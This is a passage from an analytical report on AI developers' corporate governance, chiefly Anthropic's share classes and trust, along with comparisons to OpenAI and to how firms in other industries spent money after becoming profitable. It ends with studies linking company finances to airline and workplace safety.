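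The founders' control depends on most of them agreeing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the Class F share otherwise follows the Class A votes. In that case, if public shareholders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal to pay out spare cash, the founders' 50.1% would split the same way and the proposal would pass. A serious disagreement among the founders about safety could therefore leave the decision to the shareholders they wanted protection from.

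The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it, so if only three remain, two people could control a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

### What the founders' votes protect

The founders' votes protect Anthropic from hostile takeovers and from shareholders who want to replace the leadership after a delayed release, but not from founders who want to scale faster. Jensen's worry applies more strongly to a company like this, because the people in control bear only a small part of any loss. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' shares make up about a tenth of the company, and each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave them with around 2% between them.

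Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, found that the more insiders' votes exceeded their financial stake, the less outside shareholders valued the company's cash and the more often managers made acquisitions that reduced the company's worth. Investors in technology companies don't seem to mind this gap very much, however. According to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited by Lichtenberg, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of unusually promising companies can demand more votes, which may explain much of the difference.

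A smaller financial stake could make the founders more careful. At the listing price of $83, each held shares worth about $20 billion, so a delay that lowered the price by 10% would have cost them $2 billion each. After they give away 80%, the same fall would cost them $400 million each. That is still a lot of money, but losing it probably wouldn't change how someone with billions left would want to live.

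Shareholders sometimes want more caution than founders do. The Jerusalem Post reports that Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter. If ordinary shareholders had controlled Meta, they might have forced it to act sooner, although most of them could also have voted for profit. Anthropic's structure would block a shareholder campaign for safety as easily as one for higher profits.

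### Could the trust stop the founders?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to guard against the founders as well as the investors. It has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Its members in October included the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. According to loops, the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither shareholders nor founders can simply vote them out.

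The trust can act against the chief executive through a majority of directors, but only slowly and indirectly. Under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That would have given the trust time to object to some of the largest decisions, but not necessarily to an ordinary release.

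The trust also has to use its powers. It had the right to choose a majority of the board, but when loops described the structure in October, one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others, and the chief executive could break ties under the charter then in force.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while a substantial part of the staff supports it or stays neutral. This weakness wouldn't be entirely new, because Anthropic said when it first described the trust in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The new arrangement appears to give more of that power to people inside the company.

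That probably protects better against impatient investors than against Anthropic's own ambitions. Employees know much more about the models than outside shareholders do, and some joined because of the company's concern with safety. But they also own shares, so they would lose money if the trust blocked a profitable model. In 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees lose their Class E votes if they join a competitor, as Rijo notes, but those votes have no cash value, so this wouldn't stop many people from leaving.

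Outsiders could not examine the trust's rules until recently. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), complained in October that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus.

Mowshowitz also objects that the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The members' backgrounds fit this description. They have run a health charity, a central bank and a national security institute, and the newest is a physicist. They may be good at noticing executives' conflicts of interest, but they would need technical advice to judge whether a model is safe. Anthropic's board does have a safety and risk committee. In October it consisted of the chief executive of Novartis, a drug company,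 and a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

The trust will matter more when the founders leave. Its Class T share doesn't expire, so after the Class F share disappears, public shareholders will elect only the three directors whom the trust doesn't appoint. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders who disliked the company's caution would need years to replace even the directors they elect.

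### What public benefit status adds

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty mainly protects directors from lawsuits for giving up profit. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic warns buyers in its prospectus that it may make decisions "that may conflict with short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests".

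The duty does much less to force a company to be careful. Under Delaware law, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, they have no personal interest in it, and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A shareholder who sued Anthropic for releasing a model too early would therefore have a weak case, as would one who sued over a delay. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 Anthropic shares.

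Anthropic (2026) also publishes an annual *Public Benefit Report*, in which it assesses its own progress on goals such as solving the technical problems of AI safety. The trust adds a commentary, and criticism from the trustees could embarrass the company, but the report can't force it to change its plans.

The non-voting Class N shares address a narrower risk, that a supplier or rival could use its votes to influence Anthropic. Amazon has also agreed to keep its stake at or below 12%, according to Rijo. If a strategic partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they become Class A shares, which carry votes but still fall under the 49.9% limit. These terms don't limit what a partner can ask for when Anthropic next needs chips.

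### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025, and its overseers have stronger formal powers. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven. According to Stokel-Walker, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI gave it this authority in an agreement with California's attorney general. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no equally explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus about who has the final say over a dangerous model.

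The committee would have to overrule a decision that normally belongs to Altman or someone he designates. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it harder for them to act as outsiders. But the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. So does the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

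The foundation also has much more to lose from caution than Anthropic's trust does. It owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that would be worth $325 billion at November's valuation. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation more than $32 billion that it could have spent on charity. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The trust's share in Anthropic has no claim on profits, so its trustees face no such loss.

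OpenAI's investors can't vote the foundation out, but as long as the company is losing money, they can refuse to cover the cost of the foundation's decisions. If the Safety and Security Committee halted a model that OpenAI was counting on for revenue, the company would need new money sooner and would have to explain the halt to the investors it asked.

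## What did companies in other industries do after they became profitable?

Anthropic has covered its costs for less than a year, which is too short to show how a developer behaves once it is used to funding itself. Companies in other industries have longer records. For each company, the useful facts are when it began to cover its costs, whether it raised more capital afterwards, whether it invested more or less, and how close its rivals were. Most of the companies below invested more once they could pay for it themselves. The clearest exception is the American shale oil industry, where investors demanded cash instead of growth.

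### Amazon

Amazon used its better finances to compete harder almost as soon as they improved. In 2000, observers had compared the online retailer's monthly losses with its cash and calculated that it would be out of business by December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon Reports Its First Profit* (January 2002). After the recovery, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, wrote in its *2001 Annual Report* that the company had spent four years pursuing growth and almost two years cutting costs, and could now afford to do both. Amazon passed some of the savings on to customers through lower prices, expecting the extra sales to reduce its cost per item and pay for further price cuts.

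Amazon was much more cautious about equipment. It spent only $46 million on equipment and software in 2003, less than 1% of sales, although its free cash flow rose from $135 million in 2002 to $346 million in 2003. Amazon (2004) reported that it also paid off $464 million of long-term debt that year. Its first annual profit was $35 million, but it would have made a tiny loss without an accounting gain on money that its subsidiaries owed each other.

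In his *2004 Letter to Shareholders*, Bezos (2005) used an invented transport company to explain why he paid more attention to cash than to profit. Each machine costs $160 million, lasts four years and brings in $50 million of cash a year. If sales double every year, annual profit climbs from $10 million to $80 million, but over four years the company spends $530 million more than it takes in. If it buys only one machine and doesn't grow, it takes in $40 million more than it spends.

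Amazon's retail business, by contrast, needed little equipment, and its customers paid before it had to pay its suppliers, so growth brought in cash. A frontier developer is more like the transport company, since it must pay for compute before it can sell more.

Amazon moved closer to that position when it expanded its cloud computing business. Amazon's *2014 Annual Report* gives these figures:

| Year | Operating profit | Operating cash flow | Spending on property, equipment and software | Free cash flow |
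| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | $1.41 billion | $3.50 billion | $0.98 billion | $2.52 billion |
| 2012 | $0.68 billion | $4.18 billion | $3.79 billion | $0.40 billion |
| 2014 | $0.18 billion | $6.84 billion | $4.89 billion | $1.95 billion |

Amazon's operating cash flow almost doubled in four years while its investment rose fivefold, partly for warehouses and data centers. Amazon also borrowed $6.0 billion in 2014, although it would have ended the year with more than $11 billion without the loan. In a later letter to shareholders, Amazon wrote that a senior leader had asked at a 2014 planning meeting why the company was in the cloud business at all. That question might have been harder to answer if Amazon had needed to persuade investors to pay for each data center.

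Competition doesn't fully explain the spending. Amazon had few serious rivals when it began selling cloud services in 2006, and it was investing heavily before Google and Microsoft caught up enough to start a price war in 2014. It expanded mainly because customers wanted more capacity than it had.

### Google

Google's early history is the closest match for Anthropic's, because Google was profitable, its founders kept most of their control, and it sold shares without needing the money. It became profitable in 2001, after launching its advertising system AdWords, and held $455 million in March 2004, according to its *Form S-1* (2004). The filing gave only general uses for the money Google would raise, such as research, equipment and possible acquisitions. More than 500 people already held Google's shares or options, so American rules would soon have required it to publish its accounts even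 if it had stayed private.

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wanted protection from investors so that they could take more risks. In their *Founders' IPO Letter*, they told investors that Google had enough cash to fund itself, so it could accept short-term costs. They refused to forecast quarterly earnings and warned that they would back some projects with only a 10% chance of success. They also gave existing shareholders ten votes per share. Together with the chief executive, Eric Schmidt, they held 37.6% of the votes after the listing, less than the 50.1% that Anthropic's founders control.

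Google raised more money from investors twice within two years of listing. In September 2005 it sold $4.18 billion of shares at $295 each, more than three times the listing price of $85, according to Reuters' *Google sells US$4.18bln in stock, a recent record*. It offered 14,159,265 shares, matching the first eight digits of pi after the decimal point, so it probably didn't base the amount on a spending plan. It raised another $2.1 billion in April 2006.

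Google also increased its investment quickly. Redmond Channel Partner's *Google 4Q Earnings Nearly Triple* (2007) reported that the company's equipment spending rose from $838 million in 2005 to $1.9 billion in 2006 and that its workforce nearly doubled. According to Google's *10-K for the Fiscal Year Ended December 31, 2006*, research spending tripled between 2004 and 2006 but stayed at about 12% of revenue. Google still had $11.2 billion at the end of 2006, more than half of it from the two later share sales.

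Google was ahead of Yahoo and Microsoft in search, but they were still competing with it. It handled about 46% of searches in November 2005, a slightly larger share than in June, according to NewsWatch's *Google's profit surges 82% with advertising boom* (2006). Google did not slow down despite its lead and its cash, though it could have done so far more easily than Anthropic can. Google's equipment spending in 2006 was about 18% of its revenue, while Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 was 58% of its revenue, and Anthropic has promised to pay for much more compute.

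### Tesla

Tesla, the electric carmaker, made its first full-year profit, $721 million, in 2020. It would have made a loss without the $1.6 billion it earned by selling emissions credits to other carmakers. In January of that year its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts that raising money made no sense because Tesla expected to generate cash even while it grew, but the company announced a share sale two weeks later.

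Tesla raised about $2.3 billion by selling shares in February 2020, $5 billion in September and $5 billion in December. That year, its business produced $2.8 billion more than it spent on operations and equipment. The most plausible reason for the sales is the share price, which rose about eightfold over the year. By December, Tesla could raise $5 billion by selling less than 1% of the company. Musk's reasoning in January may have been sincere, but it stopped mattering once Tesla could raise money so cheaply.

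Tesla's spending on factories and equipment then rose from $1.3 billion in 2019 to $6.5 billion in 2021, as it built plants near Berlin and in Texas. Its operating cash flow of $11.5 billion in 2021 more than covered that year's spending, so the share sales mainly gave Tesla a reserve and helped it repay debt. Tesla was ahead of the older carmakers in electric cars, though they were investing heavily to catch up. When competition increased in 2023, Tesla repeatedly cut its prices. Its profits let it make cuts that some unprofitable rivals could hardly afford to match.

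### Netflix

Netflix, by contrast, told shareholders in January 2021 that it no longer needed external financing for its day-to-day operations. It had borrowed roughly $15 billion since 2011, mostly to pay for programs, according to Quartz's *Netflix says it doesn't need to raise debt anymore*. S&P Global reported that Netflix's free cash flow rose from minus $3.3 billion in 2019 to $1.9 billion in 2020, and that it held $8.2 billion in cash. The improvement was partly temporary because the pandemic had interrupted filming and delayed some costs. Netflix expected only to break even in 2021.

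The announcement came as competition was increasing. Engadget's *Netflix grows to over 200 million subscribers globally* noted that Disney+, HBO Max and Peacock had all recently launched and that Paramount+ was about to. Netflix didn't use its independence to spend less on competing with them. Fortune's *Why Netflix stock is jumping yet again* (2021) put Netflix's planned spending on new programs that year at close to $20 billion.

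Netflix lost about 200,000 subscribers in the first quarter of 2022 and almost a million in the second. Its shares fell 35% in one day in April. It had enough cash to ignore the share price for a while, but it changed course within months. It laid off several hundred employees, began charging households that shared passwords, and introduced a cheaper subscription with advertisements, which it had resisted for years. It also held its spending on programs at roughly $17 billion a year instead of raising it. Free cash flow reached $6.9 billion in 2023, partly because strikes halted filming, and Netflix spent about $6 billion buying back its shares.

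Investors were probably only part of the reason Netflix introduced advertising, because losing customers would have alarmed a company with no shareholders too. Still, the decision suggests that self-funding may not protect a company's principles, since Netflix gave up a long-standing commercial policy when it didn't need to raise money.

Netflix's rivals made it easier for the company to stop increasing its budget. Disney's streaming services lost about $4 billion in the 2022 financial year, and investors who had rewarded subscriber growth now wanted profits from all the streaming companies. Disney and Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of HBO Max, cut their own spending. In the earlier example of Ferrow and its rival, the reward for impressing investors would fall for both firms at once, and both would then spend less. Netflix's own cash flow couldn't have held down spending at all three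 companies by itself.

### Shale oil producers

Output from an American shale oil well usually falls by more than half in its first year, so producers have to keep drilling to maintain their production. AI developers face a somewhat similar problem, because their models lose value as newer ones appear.

During the 2010s, shale companies spent much more than they earned, and lenders and shareholders covered the difference. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2020 that the industry's free cash flow since 2010 totaled negative $300 billion, and counted more than 190 bankruptcies. After oil prices collapsed in 2020, the remaining investors wanted dividends and share buybacks. Many companies began basing executives' bonuses on cash flow or returns instead of production growth.

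Oil companies kept limiting their growth even when prices recovered. In February 2022, with oil above $90 a barrel, Pioneer Natural Resources' chief executive, Scott Sheffield, said the company would grow by no more than 5% a year even if the price reached $150 or $200. The following month, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas asked oil and gas executives why listed producers were limiting growth, and 59% said the main reason was investors' pressure for spending discipline. Private producers, which had fewer outside shareholders to satisfy, added drilling rigs faster.

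So investors can slow down a profitable industry, and the companies under less investor pressure expanded more. Other causes may have contributed to the restraint. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Sheffield had tried to coordinate output with other producers. He denied this, and the commission set aside its order against him in 2025. The restraint was also limited, since American oil production reached a record in 2023.

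Shale is a weak guide to frontier AI in one important respect. Every producer sells nearly the same oil at the world market price, so a company that grows slowly doesn't lose its customers to one that grows quickly. Its shareholders can ask for restraint without worrying, as an AI developer's shareholders must, that its product will become obsolete.

### Chipmaking, where each generation costs more

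Advanced chip manufacturing has more in common with frontier AI. Every two or three years, the leading manufacturers introduce a process that fits more transistors onto a chip and requires more expensive factories. About two dozen companies made chips with the most advanced processes in the early 2000s. By 2020 only Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung and Intel remained.

So many manufacturers dropped out because their revenue was too small to pay for new factories. If a manufacturer must build a $20 billion factory every two years and can afford to spend 35% of its revenue on equipment, it needs almost $29 billion of revenue a year. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer with about $6 billion of revenue, gave up on the next process in August 2018. It stayed in business by making the many older kinds of chip used in cars, phones and industrial machines, and it listed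 its shares in 2021.

An AI developer that left the frontier might have a harder time than a chipmaker that did. Competitors can often match last year's AI model for much less than it originally cost, while making older chips still requires building or buying a factory.

TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It began in 1987 with money from Taiwan's government, the Dutch electronics company Philips and local investors, and was profitable by the early 1990s. Since then it has paid for most of its growth from its own revenue.

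TSMC made its most important spending decision after the financial crisis. Morris Chang, the founder, returned as chief executive in 2009 and raised investment from $2.7 billion that year to $5.9 billion in 2010, about 44% of 2010 revenue. TSMC was behind Intel at the time, and demand from smartphone makers had only begun to grow. Chang could act before that demand was certain because he didn't have to persuade new investors first.

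TSMC kept increasing its investment after it took the lead in chip manufacturing. It began mass production of its 7-nanometer chips in 2018, while Intel was still struggling with a comparable process. TSMC invested $10.5 billion that year, $17.2 billion in 2020 and $36.3 billion in 2022. A secure lead and plenty of cash were not enough to make it ease off. Customers wanted more of its advanced chips than it could make, and Samsung and Intel were both trying to catch up.

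Companies that could fund themselves sometimes still raised outside money. TSMC issued billions of dollars of bonds between 2020 and 2022, when interest rates were mostly low. In 2021, its operating cash flow of about NT$1.1 trillion covered NT$840 billion of investment and about NT$270 billion of dividends, with almost nothing left over.

TSMC seems to have become careful about building too much. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that he was very nervous about a plan to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and that it would be a disaster if TSMC wasn't careful. Making chips for many competing customers gives TSMC protection that an AI developer doesn't have, because if one AI company loses ground to another, both may still buy from TSMC.

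Intel had been profitable for decades and had the best manufacturing in the chip industry in the early 2010s. From 2011 to 2020, it returned about $80 billion to shareholders by buying back its own shares. Critics often cite Intel and Boeing as companies that put their share price ahead of their engineering.

| Period | Intel's spending on factories and equipment | Intel's share buybacks | TSMC's spending on factories and equipment |
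| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–2015 | $50 billion | $35 billion | $43 billion |
| 2016–2020 | $67 billion | $45 billion | $64 billion |
| 2021–2024 | $93 billion | $2 billion | $126 billion |

These figures make it hard to blame the buybacks for Intel's loss of its lead. Intel invested more than TSMC in both periods when it fell behind. It also spent about $119 billion on research and development between 2011 and 2020, roughly five times as much as TSMC, though Intel's total includes the cost of designing chips, which TSMC doesn't do. TSMC also returned money to its shareholders, paying about $50 billion in dividends over the decade, about the same as Intel.

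Intel's technical choices explain more of the delay to its 10-nanometer process, which was supposed to arrive around 2016 but didn't reach high-volume production until 2019. Bob Swan, then the chief executive, said Intel had been too aggressive in trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area, when doubling was normal. Intel also tried to do this without extreme ultraviolet lithography, a new way of printing very fine patterns on chips.

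Lack of money wasn't the reason for that choice. In 2012 Intel committed about $4 billion to ASML, the Dutch company developing the machines, far more than TSMC or Samsung did. TSMC was nevertheless selling chips made with the machines in 2019, and Intel's first such chips came in 2023.

Intel had also missed most of the smartphone market. It had declined to make the processor for the first iPhone, and Apple later became one of TSMC's largest customers. Apple's orders paid for TSMC's factories and gave its engineers a lot of practice with each new process.

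William Lazonick and Matt Hopkins argued in a 2021 essay for the Institute for New Economic Thinking that Intel's buybacks caused the company's decline. In their view, Intel's executives gave too little attention to long-term investment because they were paid largely in shares. Some evidence supports this. Intel's investment fell from $10.1 billion in 2014 to $7.3 billion in 2015, just as its 10-nanometer process was running late, and in 2016 it announced 12,000 job cuts. But Intel still invested so much that it is difficult to name a project it abandoned for lack of cash.

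Intel's earlier spending on buybacks mattered more when the company tried to recover. After Pat Gelsinger became chief executive in 2021, it stopped buying back shares and began building factories on a much larger scale. Between 2022 and 2024, it spent about $40 billion more on equipment than it generated in operating cash flow. In the previous decade, it had spent enough on buybacks to cover that gap twice.

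Intel sold part-ownership of some factories to investment firms and stopped paying dividends. In 2025 it took money from SoftBank, its competitor Nvidia, and the American government, which became its largest shareholder. Intel had funded itself for decades, but within about five years it came to depend on strategic investors. Buybacks weren't the only reason, since Intel was also losing sales to AMD and had largely missed the boom in AI chips. Still, keeping the money it spent on buybacks would have given it more time and better terms.

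Samsung's experience is another reason to doubt that cash decides who leads. It could draw on profits from memory chips and phones, and it spent heavily on its plants. It still fell behind TSMC, too, in making chips for other companies.

The chip industry's history therefore gives AI developers little reason to slow down. TSMC spent its revenue on the next generation of chips and became the leader, while Intel returned much of its money to shareholders through buybacks and lost its lead. Even if the buybacks didn't cause Intel's decline, a chief executive who believes they did will be reluctant to slow down.

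### What companies do with unexpected money

These histories make it difficult to isolate the effect of the money itself. Google had more cash in 2006 because its business was growing, and a growing business also has more opportunities worth investing in. To separate the effect of cash from that of better opportunities, *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) studied American companies that won money in lawsuits about old disputes. It started with 110 companies and excluded every case in which the outcome might have changed the company's prospects, for example by weakening an active competitor. It also excluded small awards, companies with incomplete records and companies that had lost their cases, which left 11 companies.

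The median award was worth 22% of the company's assets. The companies used the money in these ways:

| Use | Median result |
| --- | --- |
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6% of the award |
| Acquisitions | 101% of the award |
| Dividends | No increase |
| Extra share buybacks | 15% of the award |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% of the award |
| Long-term debt | Up 46% |

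The rows don't add up to 100% because each shows the median for that use, and because some companies borrowed to spend more than they had won. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business. When companies bought back shares, they mostly bought them from large outside shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Three companies made no significant acquisitions, and all three merged with other companies within three years.

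Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers mainly wanted their companies to survive and stay independent, with themselves in charge. If so, an AI developer's leaders would use spare cash to make the company harder for outsiders to control. Having money also made it easier for the companies in the study to raise more, and their debt increased. Anthropic, Google and Tesla all sold shares when they least needed the money.

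The study is less useful for predicting how much a developer would invest. The median company's market value was only about half the accounting value of its assets, a sign that investors thought it had few good projects. Frontier developers are in the opposite position. Jamesbury, a maker of mechanical equipment, was the company most like them. It built a plant for new products and increased its investment by more than twice the amount of its award. But by the study's main measure of performance, even Jamesbury would have been worth more if it had put the money in the bank.

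Sudipto Dasgupta, Thomas Noe and Zhen Wang found that companies first use extra cash flow to reduce debt and build up reserves, and invest more later, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2012). Amazon followed almost exactly this order, and began spending heavily on data centers about seven years after its first profits. An AI developer that seems restrained in the first year or two after it becomes profitable may just be reducing debt and building reserves before it invests more.

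### How the companies compare

| Company | When it began to cover its costs | Capital raised afterwards | Investment afterwards | Rivals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 2002 | Repaid debt at first, then borrowed $6.0 billion in 2014 | Low for years, then up fivefold from 2010 to 2014 | Many in retail, few in cloud computing at first |
| Google | 2001 | Listed in 2004 and sold $6.3 billion more shares by 2006 | More than doubled in 2006 | Yahoo and Microsoft, some way behind |
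| Tesla | 2019 to 2020 | $12.3 billion of shares in 2020 | Up fivefold from 2019 to 2021 | Behind in electric cars but investing heavily |
| Netflix | 2020, measured by free cash flow | None for daily operations | Roughly level after 2021 | Several new services, most of them losing money |
| Shale producers | About 2021 | Mostly repaid debt and paid shareholders | Grew slowly despite high prices | Many, selling the same product |
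| TSMC | Early 1990s | Some bonds, but mostly used its own cash | $5.9 billion in 2010, $36.3 billion in 2022 | Intel ahead until about 2018, Samsung close |
| Intel | Decades before 2010 | Outside partners and the American government in the 2020s | Slightly more than TSMC's until 2020, then less | TSMC overtook it |

Of the companies in the table, Netflix and the shale producers showed the most restraint. In their industries, unlike the others, investors wanted cash from every company, so each could hold back without expecting its rivals to race ahead. No company in the table slowed down on its own because it had become rich, though Intel gave away money it could have invested.

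This is a small and selective group. These companies are famous because something dramatic happened to them, and a company that became profitable and then grew slowly would be less likely to attract attention. The table also leaves out companies that invested too much and failed, such as Elpida, a Japanese maker of memory chips. Elpida reported small profits in two consecutive financial years, then went bankrupt in February 2012 after prices fell and it couldn't refinance its debts. Including such companies would make reinvesting every dollar look less likely to succeed, although it might still look just as common.

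The comparison probably also understates the pressure on AI developers. Bezos wrote to shareholders in 1997 that market leadership would make Amazon stronger, but he expected that "a number of companies will see significant benefit" from online commerce. Google, Netflix and TSMC also had strong reasons to lead their markets, but they could have survived coming second, with fewer customers and lower profits. If the heads of AI companies see their race as deciding humanity's future, as Trout argues, they have much less reason to settle for a profitable second place, however much cash they have.

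## Do companies with more money take more care over safety?

A company that keeps growing after it becomes profitable could spend some of the extra money on safety. Economists have looked for this effect in industries where accidents are frequent enough to study, mainly airlines and manufacturing. They have usually found that companies in financial trouble have more accidents. There is much less evidence that more money makes a financially healthy company safer, and Boeing made its worst mistakes with the 737 MAX while it was earning billions of dollars a year.

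### Why money might help, and why it might not

Companies pay for safety now and get most of the benefit later. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) argues that this makes safety easy to cut. A factory that puts off replacing a worn part saves money immediately, while the extra injuries may take years to appear. Managers also find it hard to show investors which accidents their spending prevented. So a company that is short of cash may turn down a precaution that would eventually save more money than it costs.

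A company close to bankruptcy also has little left to lose. Trout lists this among the reasons companies take too little care, and lawyers call such companies "judgment-proof" because they couldn't pay the damages a court might award. Suppose Ferrow, the hypothetical developer, can spend $1 billion to remove a 1% risk of an accident that would do $500 billion of damage. The precaution prevents $5 billion of damage on average, so for society it is well worth the money. But if Ferrow is worth $20 billion, its owners can't lose more than that, and the precaution saves them $0.2 billion on average. If Ferrow is worth $150 billion, the precaution saves them $1.5 billion on average, and they should be willing to pay for it.

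That reasoning assumes that a court would hold Ferrow responsible. If there were only an even chance of proving that Ferrow caused the accident, the precaution would save the owners of the richer Ferrow $0.75 billion, less than it costs. Extra cash wouldn't change their minds, because they could already afford the precaution and had decided against it. The possibility of a government rescue, which Trout also lists, would weaken the incentive further.

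### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared profits and accidents at 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Because accidents reduce profits, Rose compared each year's accidents with the airline's profit margin from the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) went with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

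Rose's main estimate of the effect of profits on safety falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so good management at some airlines is less likely to explain both their profits and their safety.

The link between profits and accidents was strongest at smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear link at the largest ones. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of profit margin also went with 4% to 8% fewer reports of dangerous events that didn't end in serious injury or major damage. The largest airlines reported more of these events when they were more profitable, though a safety-conscious airline may also be more willing to report its mistakes. Rose suggests that large airlines may have had easier access to money, or that federal inspectors may have watched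 them more closely. Frontier AI developers have had easy access to money for most of their existence, but they have never had safety inspectors like those in aviation.

According to Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991), an earlier study by Devra Golbe (1986) found that the more profitable of 11 airlines in the 1960s had slightly more accidents, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A sample that small could hardly have settled the question. The average airline in Rose's own data had about 1.35 accidents a year, and at that rate 11 airlines would have about 119 in eight years. An effect as large as Rose's would prevent about nine of them, but chance alone could easily change the total by 11.

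Other studies mostly agree with Rose. Evans's 1989 study of about 100 airlines gave almost the same estimate. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1997 study by Dionne and colleagues, which also found fewer serious accidents at airlines with higher margins. In that study, debt made a difference only at airlines that owed more than they owned.

A study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a less simple relationship between money and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their targets. Each 10% departure from the target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If lack of money were the only problem, the airlines furthest below their targets should have been the most dangerous. Peter Madsen, who wrote the study, suspects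 that airlines close to a target cut safety spending to reach it, without consciously deciding to take the risk.

Financial trouble also affects everyday service. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, found that airlines in financial distress lost or delayed more bags and arrived late more often. Their service got worse even though passengers who lost bags could switch to another airline. Distressed airlines might be even more willing to neglect maintenance, which passengers can't see, although regulators check maintenance much more carefully than baggage.

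### Factories and products

Cohn and Wardlaw had far more data than the airline researchers. They matched injury records from 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for the years 2002 to 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 cents per dollar of assets, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. For a factory with 1,000 workers and an average injury rate, that means about 43 injuries instead of 41. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose slightly more, by 6.5%.

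A company's cash mattered less than its debt. Companies with large cash balances had fewer injuries, but the relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. The safer companies may have had more cash because they were better run. This weakens the case for expecting a developer to become more careful just because its reserves have grown.

Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. To make the results comparable, they estimated the effect of a change in cash flow worth about 15 cents per dollar of assets:

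| Event | Companies affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A one-time tax cut in 2004 on foreign profits brought back to the United States | Companies with foreign profits had more cash | 8.7% fewer | The size of the gain is an estimate |
| The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Companies with a lot of debt due had less cash | 11.9% more | Injury trends already differed before the crisis |
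| Changes in the oil price from 2002 to 2009 | Oil producers' other businesses had more cash when the price rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 19 companies |

The actual changes in cash flow were much smaller than 15 cents. The tax cut was worth about 4 cents per dollar of assets, and injuries fell by only about 2.4%. But the three events affected different companies, so it is unlikely that something other than money produced the same pattern each time. Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether debt mattered in the tax and oil cases, and found that the effect was stronger at companies with more debt.

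A smaller 2003 study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt broke fewer workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it counted violations rather than injuries and didn't compare each company with itself over time. A company can cut spending on training or supervision without breaking any rule.

Consumer products show a similar pattern. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that American companies with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress recalled products more often and for more serious faults. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls.

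### Companies that can afford safety but have a target to meet

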